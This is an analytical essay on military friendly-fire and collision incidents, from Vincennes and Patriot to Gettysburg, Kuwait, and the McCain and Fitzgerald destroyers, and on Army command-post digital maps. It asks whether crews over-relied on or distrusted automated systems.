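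The crew had several chances to catch the errors. One officer told the captain that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it no threat to his ship. A sailor on Vincennes checked the airline schedule but found no matching flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark operations room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

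The aircraft's altitude was the easiest thing to check, but it appeared in real time only on the individual consoles, not on the large displays. The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who had a console in front of him. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that a quick look at that console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable.

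None of this fits algorithm aversion well. The adviser accepted a colleague's report without looking at the altitude himself, so he was not rejecting what the computer showed. The coordinator may have come closer to rejecting the data, if he read his console correctly and refused to believe it, but there is no evidence of what he saw.

The reviewers disagreed on how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The chairman doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield would still have been approaching the ship without answering. Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data, but that he acted prudently given what his crew told him. American officers were judging an American ship, which is a reason for caution about the finding that he acted prudently.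 The finding about the system's data is better supported because it rests on recordings.

### Patriot, 2003: crews trained to trust the label

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's software had misclassified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot was there to engage only these two kinds of missile and had no general role against aircraft.

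The board found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie had produced one track, the imaginary classifier from the base-rate example would have raised about 410 false alarms, and only about 2 percent of its "missile" labels would have been right.

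The real Patriot was much better than that. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of possible chances to observe friendly aircraft, and they fired on two. That count leaves out any false labels that crews caught in time, so it doesn't show how accurate the labels were. Still, mistaken firings at a rate of roughly one in a million chances, or less, killed three people in a month.

The crews' other sources of information were poor. Mode IV IFF, which was supposed to identify friendly aircraft, "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A battery also received little information from other radars. Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The Register (2004) reported that British findings on the Tornado also included a failure of the aircraft's IFF, along with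 inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

Training had made it harder for crews to question the label. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing which found that Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". They had practised for a situation in which a missile label was likely to be right, but were then deployed where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

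It is hard to show that either crew relied too heavily on the software by the first section's test, because they had little to judge by except a label and an unreliable IFF system. The case is stronger against the people who set the procedures, who had the exercise results on Mode IV and could have expected friendly aircraft to far outnumber enemy missiles. Even this is a judgement about the system as a whole, because the board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused each incident.

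The board recommended giving operators more control. More control alone may not be enough, since the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of it and accurate data. The board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor gives the operator evidence that an aircraft is friendly without relying on the classifier or the transponder, but an enemy who learns where the corridor is can use it too.

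### Gettysburg, 2024: a fault the watch didn't know about

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members ejected before impact and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second jet, but that missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been attacking the ships that night with drones and cruise missiles. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy investigation released in December 2025, the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

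Gettysburg had two automatic ways of recognising a friendly jet, and both had been failing. The first, its IFF system, sometimes displayed old data or failed to match replies with tracks from the ships' sensor-sharing network. The second, Link 16, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours earlier that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

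The sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF system wasn't working, and investigators blamed a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Air Force Times reported that the sailors tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. A crew that thinks a failed IFF set is working will treat the lack of a reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

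Several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF system had often failed before the shooting, but the crew had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The belief that all the aircraft had landed could also have been checked with the carrier. But the ships were badly prepared to share information, because Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.

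In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake) on the cruiser. The summary did not mention the equipment faults, though a Navy officer told reporters that other ships had the same IFF problem. Replacing Gettysburg's captain could not have fixed the IFF problem. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

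Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the carrier group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what the ships had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have prevented the second shot, but one given even two minutes later would have been too late. The delay could still have endangered a third Super Hornet, which the cruiser targeted but didn't fire on.

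The investigators concluded that the captain of Gettysburg had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire neither responsible nor prudent. Fogarty had criticized the captain of Vincennes much less, though he had also acted on false information from his crew. One possible reason is that the captain of Gettysburg had more time to discover the problem. His ship's faults had recurred for weeks, and the investigators thought he had been in a position to understand and reduce the risk. On Vincennes, the false reports came within about four minutes.

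### Kuwait, 2026: no published cause

On 2 March 2026, during the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM gave no cause and said it was investigating.

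Later reports pointed to a fighter rather than the ground battery that "air defences" might suggest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three jets, but could not confirm it. Air Data News found the visible damage consistent with a missile from behind, but noted that neither government had confirmed which weapon was involved.

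In September, Valduga reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that Congressional Research Service figures listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire. That listing does not establish why they were shot down. If a fighter pilot fired, he may have misread his radar, followed a ground controller's instruction or misidentified the jets by eye. IFF could also have failed on either side. The loss of three aircraft makes a persistent mistake more plausible than a momentary slip, but the mistake could have been human or technical.

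### Overreliance, distrust or a broken feed

| Case | What the system showed | What the crew believed | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft sending Mode III, under the crew's own "F-14" tag | An F-14 was diving at the ship | The altitude on a console |
| Patriot | Two aircraft labelled as missiles | Not established for either crew | Very little: IFF and outside links were poor |
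| Gettysburg | Jets with no friendly identification | A cruise missile was attacking and all friendly aircraft had landed | The carrier's count of its aircraft and the record of IFF faults |
| Kuwait | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The Patriot case is the clearest example of overreliance on automation, though the overreliance shows more in the Army's procedures and training than in what is known about the two crews. The Gettysburg case was mainly a broken feed that nobody compensated for. It also involved some overreliance, because the watch treated a missing IFF reply as meaningful even though people on the ship knew that IFF kept failing. The Kuwait case can't be classified without an official cause.

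None of the four cases clearly shows distrust of the system. The Vincennes officers, who are usually cited as the example, mostly relied on each other and neglected the data. A general order to trust the system more would have helped them if it had made them look at the altitude, but it would have made the Patriot crews even less likely to question a false label.

On Gettysburg, such an order would have been useless unless the crew knew whether IFF was working. A crew can test IFF by querying an aircraft it already knows to be friendly. But the test may miss an intermittent fault, so the crew would have to repeat it throughout the watch and report any failure to whoever decides to fire.

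## Steering a ship through automated bridge systems

The watch on Gettysburg didn't know that a system they depended on had failed. On 21 August 2017, sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain made the opposite mistake, believing they had lost steering when it was working. While they tried to regain it, the ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision. Two months earlier, seven sailors had died when another destroyer, USS Fitzgerald, collided with a container ship off Japan. The Navy published its findings on the two collisions together. Both crews were tired and poorly trained, but they made quite different mistakes.

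### What a bridge team has to know

A bridge team always needs to know which station controls the rudders, which controls each propeller shaft, which ships are nearby, and where those ships are heading. The helmsman holds the wheel and may also set the speed. A second sailor, the lee helmsman, can take over speed control at the next station. The officer of the deck runs the watch and is responsible for navigating safely.

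A destroyer's two propeller shafts can spin at different speeds. If the right-hand propeller pushes harder than the left, the ship turns left even with its rudders straight. A team that watches only the rudders may be unable to explain why the ship is turning.

For each nearby ship, the team works out the closest point of approach, meaning how near the two ships will come and when. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the time *t* and distance *d* are

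$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{r} + t\,\mathbf{v}|.$$

Sailors can work out on paper how close another ship will pass by marking its radar position every three minutes or so and extending the line through the marks. A radar plotting aid calculates this automatically, but only for echoes that an operator or a preset rule has selected. Either way, the result holds only while both ships keep their course and speed.

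When two ships' courses cross, the one that has the other on its right must keep clear, and must do so early.

### How control moves between touch screens

McCain had a new Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), built by Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues report in a ProPublica investigation that it replaced the traditional controls with touch screens and combined radar data with digital maps. It let as few as three sailors run a bridge that could otherwise hold a dozen or more. They could control the ship from four places on the bridge, and the stern had a backup steering station.

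A sailor hands over speed control by transferring each shaft separately from a drop-down menu. The software can link the two shafts so that moving one control moves both, which sailors call "ganging". Transferring the shafts one at a time breaks this link, and somebody has to tick a small box to restore it.

The way steering is transferred between stations depends on the mode. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations must press a button to transfer it. In backup manual mode, the software automatically makes steering available to the other stations, and sailors at any of them can take it without the helmsman's agreement. The designers allowed this because an attack could destroy the bridge and leave nobody there able to press a button. For emergencies, the helm and the stern each also have a big red button that transfers steering to that station.

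This flexibility means that the sailor holding the wheel may not be the one steering.

### McCain: three minutes and 19 seconds

McCain's captain had lost faith in IBNS well before the collision. His engineers were calling it "unstable" by March 2017, and in August it issued 63 alerts, most about steering and most quickly fixed. He and two other captains had discussed the system and considered its automated functions too complex for crowded waters. At about 4:35 a.m. on 21 August, as the ship approached Singapore, IBNS raised another false alarm. The captain ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode, which he thought gave him more direct control. He didn't realise that the switch also removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering.

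At 5:19, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain noticed that the helmsman was having trouble steering and setting the speed at the same time. The helmsman had just taken over so that another sailor could eat, and had steered the ship alone only six times before. The captain ordered him to keep steering and hand control of the speed to the lee helmsman. The crew had barely practised this, and the captain hadn't mentioned beforehand that he might order it.

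The sailor supervising the two stations transferred the port shaft to the lee helm. Before he could transfer the starboard shaft, steering moved to the lee helm as well, at 5:20:39 according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation quoted in Professional Mariner. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken steering by accident. All three sailors at the controls denied touching anything that could have caused the transfer. The system's logs showed no malfunction, and the Navy never established who was responsible.

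The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current. When control of the steering moved to the lee helmsman's station, the rudders went to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman turned the wheel, felt no response and called out that he had lost steering. The lee helmsman could have corrected the drift, but he didn't know he had the steering.

The captain then ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman moved his control, but the shafts were no longer linked, so only the port shaft slowed, to 44 revolutions per minute, while the starboard shaft stayed at 87. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to link them, but investigators found that the shafts had kept working separately. The ship swung more than 45 degrees to the left in the next 79 seconds.

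An officer ordered the sailors at the stern to take over the steering, and one of them pressed the red button at their station at 5:23:01. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor on the bridge then pressed the red button there, thinking it would send steering to the stern, but it returned control to the bridge. Many of the crew misunderstood the button in the same way. The stern station regained control at 5:23:27. During these exchanges, the rudders had briefly swung hard left because the stern station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder when it took over.

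The sailors at the stern steered right, but too late. At 5:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call, the bow of the tanker Alnic MC tore into the sleeping quarters on McCain's port side. At its original speed of 18 knots, the destroyer would have traveled about one nautical mile in that time.

### What the crew could have noticed

The screens at both helm stations named the station that controlled the steering in a small box, in green text slightly larger than ordinary document print. Neither sailor noticed it on the dark bridge.

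The captain recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship swung left. Straight rudders can't cause a fast turn, so the propellers were the obvious thing to check. But he and his second-in-command kept working on the steering, which had given them trouble for months. One of the NTSB's 27 findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, is that nobody on the bridge was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

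Steering that has moved to another station feels the same to the sailor at the wheel as steering that has broken. The crew didn't need to know which had happened, because pressing the red button at the helm would have restored control if steering had moved, and would have wasted only a second or two if something had broken. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when the helmsman first called out would probably have prevented the collision. Miller and colleagues reported that someone pressed the button too late, while Professional Mariner reported that nobody ever pressed it.

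The crew had little chance to learn any of this. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching them had received an hour of instruction at most. The lee helmsman had come from a cruiser with a very different console. The manual on board was three years out of date, and the written procedures on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between stations. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24 hours, and the lee helmsman reported not sleeping at all that night.

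Investigators and the Navy disagreed about how much to blame the equipment. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the NTSB's report, gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB also found that the touch screens' design made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy spokesman said the system had not played a major role and blamed human error made worse by complacency and overconfidence. The NTSB's view is more convincing. IBNS worked as designed, but the design made this mistake easy because it let steering control move to another station without the helmsman's agreement and marked the change only in small print.

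The collision is a poor example of overreliance on automation, because the captain had good reason to distrust the system and his attempt to use less automation removed the safeguard. It is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either, because he had no evidence that the automated mode would be safer. The Navy's own review later referred to "known vulnerabilities" in how IBNS shifted steering and thrust, which nobody had clearly explained to the crews using it. The same review criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering its effect on sailors who had learned on older equipment. By the first section's test, the charge of overreliance applies better to those who installed the system without making sure that crews could use it.

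### Fitzgerald: working instruments that nobody used well

Fitzgerald didn't have IBNS, and its steering and engines worked normally. According to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), the officer of the deck first saw two ships on radar, 12 miles away, at about 1:08 a.m. on 17 June, 22 minutes before the collision. She tried to select them on the plotting aid but couldn't. At 10 miles, she could see a ship's lights through the window. Three ships were crossing from the right, so Fitzgerald had to keep clear of all of them. It could have slowed down, or turned well to the right and passed behind them.

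When the nearer ship, the container ship ACX Crystal, was about four miles away, the plotting aid showed that it would pass three-quarters of a mile behind Fitzgerald. The junior officer suggested slowing down, but the officer of the deck thought that would make things worse. At 1:22 the ship's log recorded an order to turn from 190 to 200 degrees, and investigators never found out why it was given.

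U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* had the ship holding a constant 190 degrees. The NTSB's version is better supported because it draws on tracking data from the other ships as well as the log. Without the turn, the NTSB calculated, Fitzgerald would have passed half a nautical mile ahead of ACX Crystal. A ship doing 21 knots covers about 2.45 nautical miles in seven minutes, so a 10-degree turn puts it

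$$2.45 \times \sin 10^\circ \approx 0.4 \text{ nautical miles}$$

to one side of its old course, which is most of that margin.

At their closing speed, the two ships were four miles apart about seven minutes before the collision, roughly when Fitzgerald turned. The officer of the deck may therefore have relied on a prediction based on the course her ship was just leaving, though the times aren't precise enough to prove this. Even if the prediction was current, the captain's orders required her to call him about any ship due to pass within three miles. She had called him about earlier traffic at 12:33 but didn't call again.

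She also had a team below. In the combat information centre, where sailors combine sensor data, seven people were supposed to track nearby ships and report them to the bridge. The radar they were using was cluttered with false echoes. A second radar was feeding clear contacts to a navigation display in the same room, but the two sailors responsible for the surface picture neither switched to that radar nor looked at the display. They also had a laptop that received the positions merchant ships broadcast automatically. A sailor with a night camera saw 80 to 100 ships during the watch. Yet several people in the room told investigators that nothing had come close enough to plot.

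The Navy found that the crew had not tuned the radars properly and that the lookouts watched only the left side, when all three ships were on the right. The junior officer looked at ACX Crystal from the right side through large binoculars, but this single late look did not replace a lookout. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japanese investigators, who had not been allowed to interview the American crew, thought the watch had been concentrating on another ship. The NTSB also found that the officer of the deck turned her attention to a second ship after checking ACX Crystal.

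The extent of the equipment faults is harder to establish. The NTSB listed only one reported fault, a dead radar display that played no part in the collision. Navy Times' *The ghost in the Fitz's machine* drew on an internal Navy report that found that sailors had stripped one console for parts and that nobody was available to fix the cluttered radar. According to Navy Times, the internal report also found broken sensors that had never been repaired. That report was written partly to help government lawyers defend the Navy against lawsuits, which makes its damaging admissions more credible. The accounts may not conflict much, because the Navy's public report also found that the crew had come to treat radar faults as routine, and such a crew may stop reporting them.

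Fatigue made all this worse. The officer of the deck had been up since 4 a.m. the previous day, apart from a one-hour nap. The camera operator was so sleepy that his supervisor made him stand up. The ship's second-in-command told investigators that he didn't trust the officer of the deck, but he hadn't told the captain. He was counting on an experienced sailor in the combat information centre to back her up, but that sailor described his own involvement with the bridge as "somewhat limited".

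ACX Crystal's crew also made mistakes. The watch officer never selected Fitzgerald on his plotting aid, and he flashed a lamp at the destroyer but did not sound his ship's whistle. Fitzgerald was harder to notice than a merchant ship because it was designed to look small on radar and was not broadcasting its position.

Fitzgerald's crew needed to use their screens more and talk to each other about what they saw, so a general warning to trust screens less would not have helped them. Advice to make fuller use of instruments would have been better for McCain's crew, but they would still have had a confusing console and no training in how to transfer control. The two collisions share some causes, including tired crews and weak oversight by the Navy, which call for the same remedies on both ships.

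### What the Navy changed

In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would start putting mechanical controls back on its destroyers in summer 2020. Miller and colleagues reported a seven-year plan to install physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and to refit 32 existing ones. With two levers side by side, a crew can see or feel when the shafts are at different settings. Physical throttles would have made McCain's second problem easier to spot, but they wouldn't have shown the helmsman that control of the steering had moved to another station.

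The Navy also sent every destroyer new instructions on IBNS. They warned that crews could transfer control by accident or lose track of where it was, and required captains to have one sailor steer and another control the speed whenever they used the system. McCain's captain had ordered the same split minutes before the collision, and the NTSB criticized him for making the change close to other ships. A crew that splits the work before entering traffic avoids that risk. In 2018 the Navy also began requiring captains to certify their crews' ability to transfer control.

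The Naval Safety Command warned that versions of the same bridge system can differ so much that a sailor qualified on one can't safely operate another. Refitting a fleet over seven years temporarily worsens this problem, because sailors move between ships with old and new controls.

To reduce fatigue, the Navy ordered ships to give sailors the same watch hours each day. On the Fitzgerald, watch hours had shifted with every rotation. After investigating the Fitzgerald collision, the NTSB recommended better training in the collision rules and in communication between the bridge and the combat information centre. It also recommended that Navy ships broadcast their positions near commercial traffic unless doing so would compromise operations.

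Collision counts are a weak test of whether these changes worked, because such accidents are rare. The first destroyer with IBNS went to sea in 2011, and the system had no major incident until 2017. If collisions like McCain's happened at random about once every six years, there would be about a 37 percent chance (*e*⁻¹) of six more years without one, even if nothing had improved.

A drill could provide better evidence. An instructor could move steering to another station without warning the helmsman and time how long the crew takes to get it back. On McCain, more than two minutes passed before anyone took control.

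## Building a shared picture in a brigade or division headquarters

An army division commands several brigades of a few thousand soldiers each, and its staff works in command posts that may be many kilometres apart. Unlike the 14 people on McCain's bridge, staff members often can't see or hear one another. The common operating picture shows them all the same map, but they can still draw different conclusions from it, or all draw the same wrong one.

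### How reports become one account

In an American division, the intelligence section tracks the enemy, the operations section runs the battle, and other sections handle artillery, supply and other functions. Suppose a drone crew reports six enemy tanks in a wood. An intelligence soldier enters the report as a red icon, ideally with its time and source. An analyst then checks whether these could be the tanks that another unit saw yesterday, three kilometres away. If so, the analyst merges the two reports. If not, the analyst counts them as six additional tanks. A more senior officer works out what the tanks are probably there to do. The current operations cell, where officers from the different sections sit together, adds the result to the shared map alongside the friendly positions.

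A staff can easily fool itself when it merges reports. Let *T* mean that the tanks really are in the wood, and *R* that somebody has reported them. The odds after a report are

$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(\text{not } T \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}.$$

Suppose the staff initially put the chance that tanks are at a location at 20 percent, or odds of one to four. If a drone crew is four times as likely to report tanks when they are there as when they aren't, one report raises the chance to 50 percent. A second, independent report of the same reliability raises it to 80 percent. But the second report may come from a neighbouring brigade that watched the same drone video and passed it on under its own name. In that case the chance should stay at 50 percent. An analyst can only tell the difference if the icon on the digital map is linked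 to a record of where each report came from.

Someone also has to decide which version to use. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) describes how the US Army wants this to work, and how it went in four large computer-simulated exercises for corps and division staffs. (A corps commands several divisions.) The Army wants the senior intelligence officer to give the commander an assessment of the enemy, and the subordinate units' intelligence officers to agree to it after going through the evidence together. It then considers the understanding of the enemy shared.

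In the exercises, the corps and divisions had no defined process for building a shared picture. Understaffed current operations cells struggled to manage the shared map. The centre recommended appointing a "conductor" for the map, which suggests that in some headquarters nobody was clearly in charge of it.

### The same map, different conclusions

Sonnenwald and Pierce (1998), in *Optimizing Collaboration in Battalion Staff Elements*, read Army doctrine, interviewed experienced officers and watched a simulated battle to study how staff officers share information. They concluded that the members of a good staff need "interwoven situational awareness", meaning that each person's knowledge overlaps with the others' and includes some idea of what the others know. They don't all need to know the same things. For example, an artillery officer and a supply officer both have to know where the front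 line is, but only the artillery officer needs to know the state of every gun, and only the supply officer needs to know the state of every road. Each also has to realise when a piece of news matters to the other.

A map helps a staff build only part of a shared picture. Sonnenwald and Pierce distinguish information about the battle from knowledge of how the staff works, such as who needs what, and from specialist knowledge. For example, engineers may mark a bridge as open, meaning open to trucks, and assume everyone knows it won't hold a tank. A planner who doesn't know this might send a tank company across.

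Small misunderstandings of this kind add up. If each of six officers reads a symbol the intended way nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all six will read it correctly only

$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

of the time. Officers who have trained together will agree more often than that, though they may also share a misreading.

Staff members can disagree even when they understand each other. Sonnenwald and Pierce describe "contested collaboration", in which staff members challenge each other's contributions, or appear to cooperate while working for their own interests and at times sabotaging the joint effort. For example, an intelligence officer who has told the commander to expect an attack in the north may keep finding reasons to discount reports from the south. Those reports might then never reach the map, and nobody looking at it would know there had been a disagreement.

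The researchers also found that frequent two-way communication seemed to help a staff perform well. This evidence is weak because performance meant how well team members thought they were doing, and people who talk to each other a lot may simply feel better about their work. Sonnenwald and Pierce called their study preliminary and presented their model as a set of hypotheses.

The 2024 exercises, which involved much larger headquarters, add some support. Commanders had started to hold a regular meeting, usually closed to most of the staff, to talk through the battle with their subordinate commanders over a digital map. The Center for Army Lessons Learned praised these meetings for their candid discussion and clear guidance. But afterwards the chief of staff or the operations officer often passed the guidance only to the planners, so everyone else kept working from the previous guidance.

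Suppose the commander decides in a meeting to cross a river in the north instead of the south. The supply section wasn't there, so it keeps moving fuel south. The supply section and the people who were at the meeting are looking at the same map, and every icon on it may be correct, but they expect the division to do different things next. The map won't show the new plan until somebody draws it.

The Army has an old remedy for this, the back-brief, in which subordinates explain in their own words how they intend to carry out an order. A commander who hears the supply officer describe fuel going south will notice the mistake. The centre found that the new meetings tended to replace a proper back-brief, because people treated the commanders' conversation as approval of the plan. This removed a check on whether the supporting plans still fitted together.

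Sonnenwald and Pierce also expected digital command posts to remove an informal apprenticeship. Software would take over the routine information gathering and calculation through which junior assistants learned how a battle works. Staffs would need more expertise just as they lost one way of acquiring it. Sonnenwald and Pierce suggested replacing the apprenticeship with realistic simulations that include the actual command software, but their study could not show whether these teach as much as years of plotting reports by hand.

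### A student staff on the Force XXI screens

The Army was already trying to build the future that Sonnenwald and Pierce described. Its Force XXI programme aimed to reorganise the service around information technology. The Army tested the idea in 1997 on a brigade task force at the National Training Center and then in a division exercise. Trials of that size involve thousands of people, so it is more useful to look at a single staff to see how officers used the screens.

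*Use and Management of Digital Information by Army Aviation Battalion Battle Staff* (Howse and Cross, 1999) reports on a five-day exercise at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in which a staff of student officers planned and ran a simulated helicopter battalion's operations using part of the Army's new digital command suite. Ten observers recorded what happened, the students filled in questionnaires, and the researchers interviewed five key members of the staff the following week. The study didn't include a second staff working with paper maps, so it can describe problems but can't show whether the screens made the staff better or worse.

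Many of the problems involved information that the icons left out. The staff had trouble tracking the source and age of icons. Enemy forces often appeared as a single symbol for a regiment, a large formation spread over a wide area, when the staff needed to know where its companies were. Threat icons didn't show whether the threat was still active or had been destroyed. The researchers also saw a need to make sure that all information from earlier missions had been cleared from the systems.

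Officers often couldn't make out important information on the large wall display because the letters and symbols were too small, too coarse or too faint. Boundary and route symbols covered up the terrain, as did open menus. These problems matter because a wall display is the most obvious way to give everyone in a command post the same view.

Howse and Cross proposed changing the colour, shape or brightness of a threat icon as its information ages. In Bryant and Smith's checkpoint experiment, a general warning that the dots were out of date made no measurable difference to the volunteers' shooting. That result doesn't rule out the proposal, because marking each icon shows which ones are old, and a staff officer usually has longer to think than someone with a rifle.

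The earlier study found no evidence that adding an information manager was the best solution, and favored dividing the work more clearly among the existing staff. The later recommendation to appoint a conductor seems to conflict with this. The difference in size may explain it, since a corps has far more people adding information to its map than a battalion does, but neither study compared staffs with and without such a person.

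The students had too little training on the software, which probably made the results look worse. The exercise was also easier than a real battle because it produced so little intelligence that some students had unrealistically light workloads. The researchers doubted that better training would have helped the observers much in recognising wrong decisions. The study therefore provides a lot of information about icons that could mislead a staff, but hardly any about how often they did.

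### The first Stryker brigade

The Army next built a whole brigade around the network, using the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. Before the first brigade left for Iraq, the Army ran an operational evaluation, which GAO, the US Congress's audit office, observed. GAO judged that the brigade could perform as designed but didn't do so consistently. It carried out combat missions well and made good use of the vehicle's speed and agility. Its weaknesses included staff planning and the use of its digital systems.

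GAO attributed the problems mainly to too little training. The Army largely agreed, although it blamed design or equipment for some of them, and it took steps to address them before the brigade deployed.

Better training didn't solve every problem. Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005) reported on a leaked study by analysts from the Center for Army Lessons Learned of the same brigade's command systems in Iraq. They found problems with speed, overheating, maintenance and how well the systems worked together. The two accounts are compatible, since a trial in the United States may not reveal how computers perform after months in Iraqi heat. But they call for different remedies, because even a well-trained staff that has learned to allow for a slow system can't see reports that haven't arrived.

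The kind of failure GAO found matters, because a staff that uses its digital systems badly may be ignoring them, operating them clumsily or trusting them too much. Only the last is overreliance, and more training in how to operate the systems won't necessarily correct it.

| Study | Who took part | Compared with | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howse and Cross | One student battalion staff, five days | No other staff | Observers' notes, questionnaires and interviews |
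| GAO | The first Stryker brigade | What the Army designed it to do | GAO's observations and analysis |
| Center for Army Lessons Learned | Corps and division staffs in four exercises | Army doctrine | Trainers' observations |

None of these studies can isolate how much the network helped, because the Stryker brigade got a new vehicle, a new organisation and a new network together. If it outperforms an older light infantry brigade, part of the difference may be due to the vehicle's armour and wheels.

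Between 2003 and 2005, the 101st Airborne Division, which had only limited digital communications, and two digitally networked Stryker brigades all operated in the same provinces of northern Iraq. Any difference in their results could have come from factors other than networking, because a division is much larger than a brigade, the units had different vehicles and training, and the fighting changed a good deal over those two years.

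Small numbers are a further difficulty. Suppose a networked brigade wins three out of four mock battles and an older brigade wins one out of four. That seems impressive. But if the network made no difference and the four wins fell at random among the eight battles, the networked brigade would still get at least three of them with probability

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{4}{1} + \binom{4}{4}\binom{4}{0}}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{17}{70} \approx 24\%.$$

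The choice of enemy also affects the result. Sensors can easily find tanks driving across open desert, so that kind of scenario will favour a networked force. Exercises at the Army's training centres can instead put such a force at a disadvantage. Bolton (2020), writing as an Army major, says in *Fixing the Information Faucet* that the centres' resident opposing force, about the size of a battalion, habitually beats formations four to six times larger. Losing to such an opponent doesn't show that a brigade's network is useless.

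### What the map lacks about the enemy

Bolton's main complaint is that the digital map shows a staff much about its own forces but almost nothing about the enemy, whose intentions the staff must work out from fragmentary information. He thinks a tidy map hides how much of this work remains, because "icons convey authority" and headquarters claim situation awareness when they only know where their own vehicles are.

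In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American battalion took Objective Peach, a bridge over the Euphrates. The battalion commander's display showed little about the Iraqi forces that then counterattacked. Even perfect tracking of friendly vehicles would not have shown him those forces.

Bolton also thinks the map makes units less likely to report their positions and enemy activity by radio. This is plausible, and it would widen the gap. If a company commander assumes headquarters can already see the situation, he may not report the trench he has just found, and nothing else will put it on the map. A staff clearing an area for artillery fire may then feel safer than it should.

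Bolton's evidence is mixed. He informally surveyed 60 people, from warrant officers to colonels along with some civilians, and found broad agreement that units rarely used the digital systems when they had an alternative. People who are annoyed with their software may be more likely to answer such a survey. He also cites a training-centre commander who said that units understood the situation better in their first 72 hours, working with paper and radio, than after they had set up their digital systems. A staff is also least tired in the first 72 hours, and the battle may grow more complicated later, so paper might explain less of the difference than he suggests.

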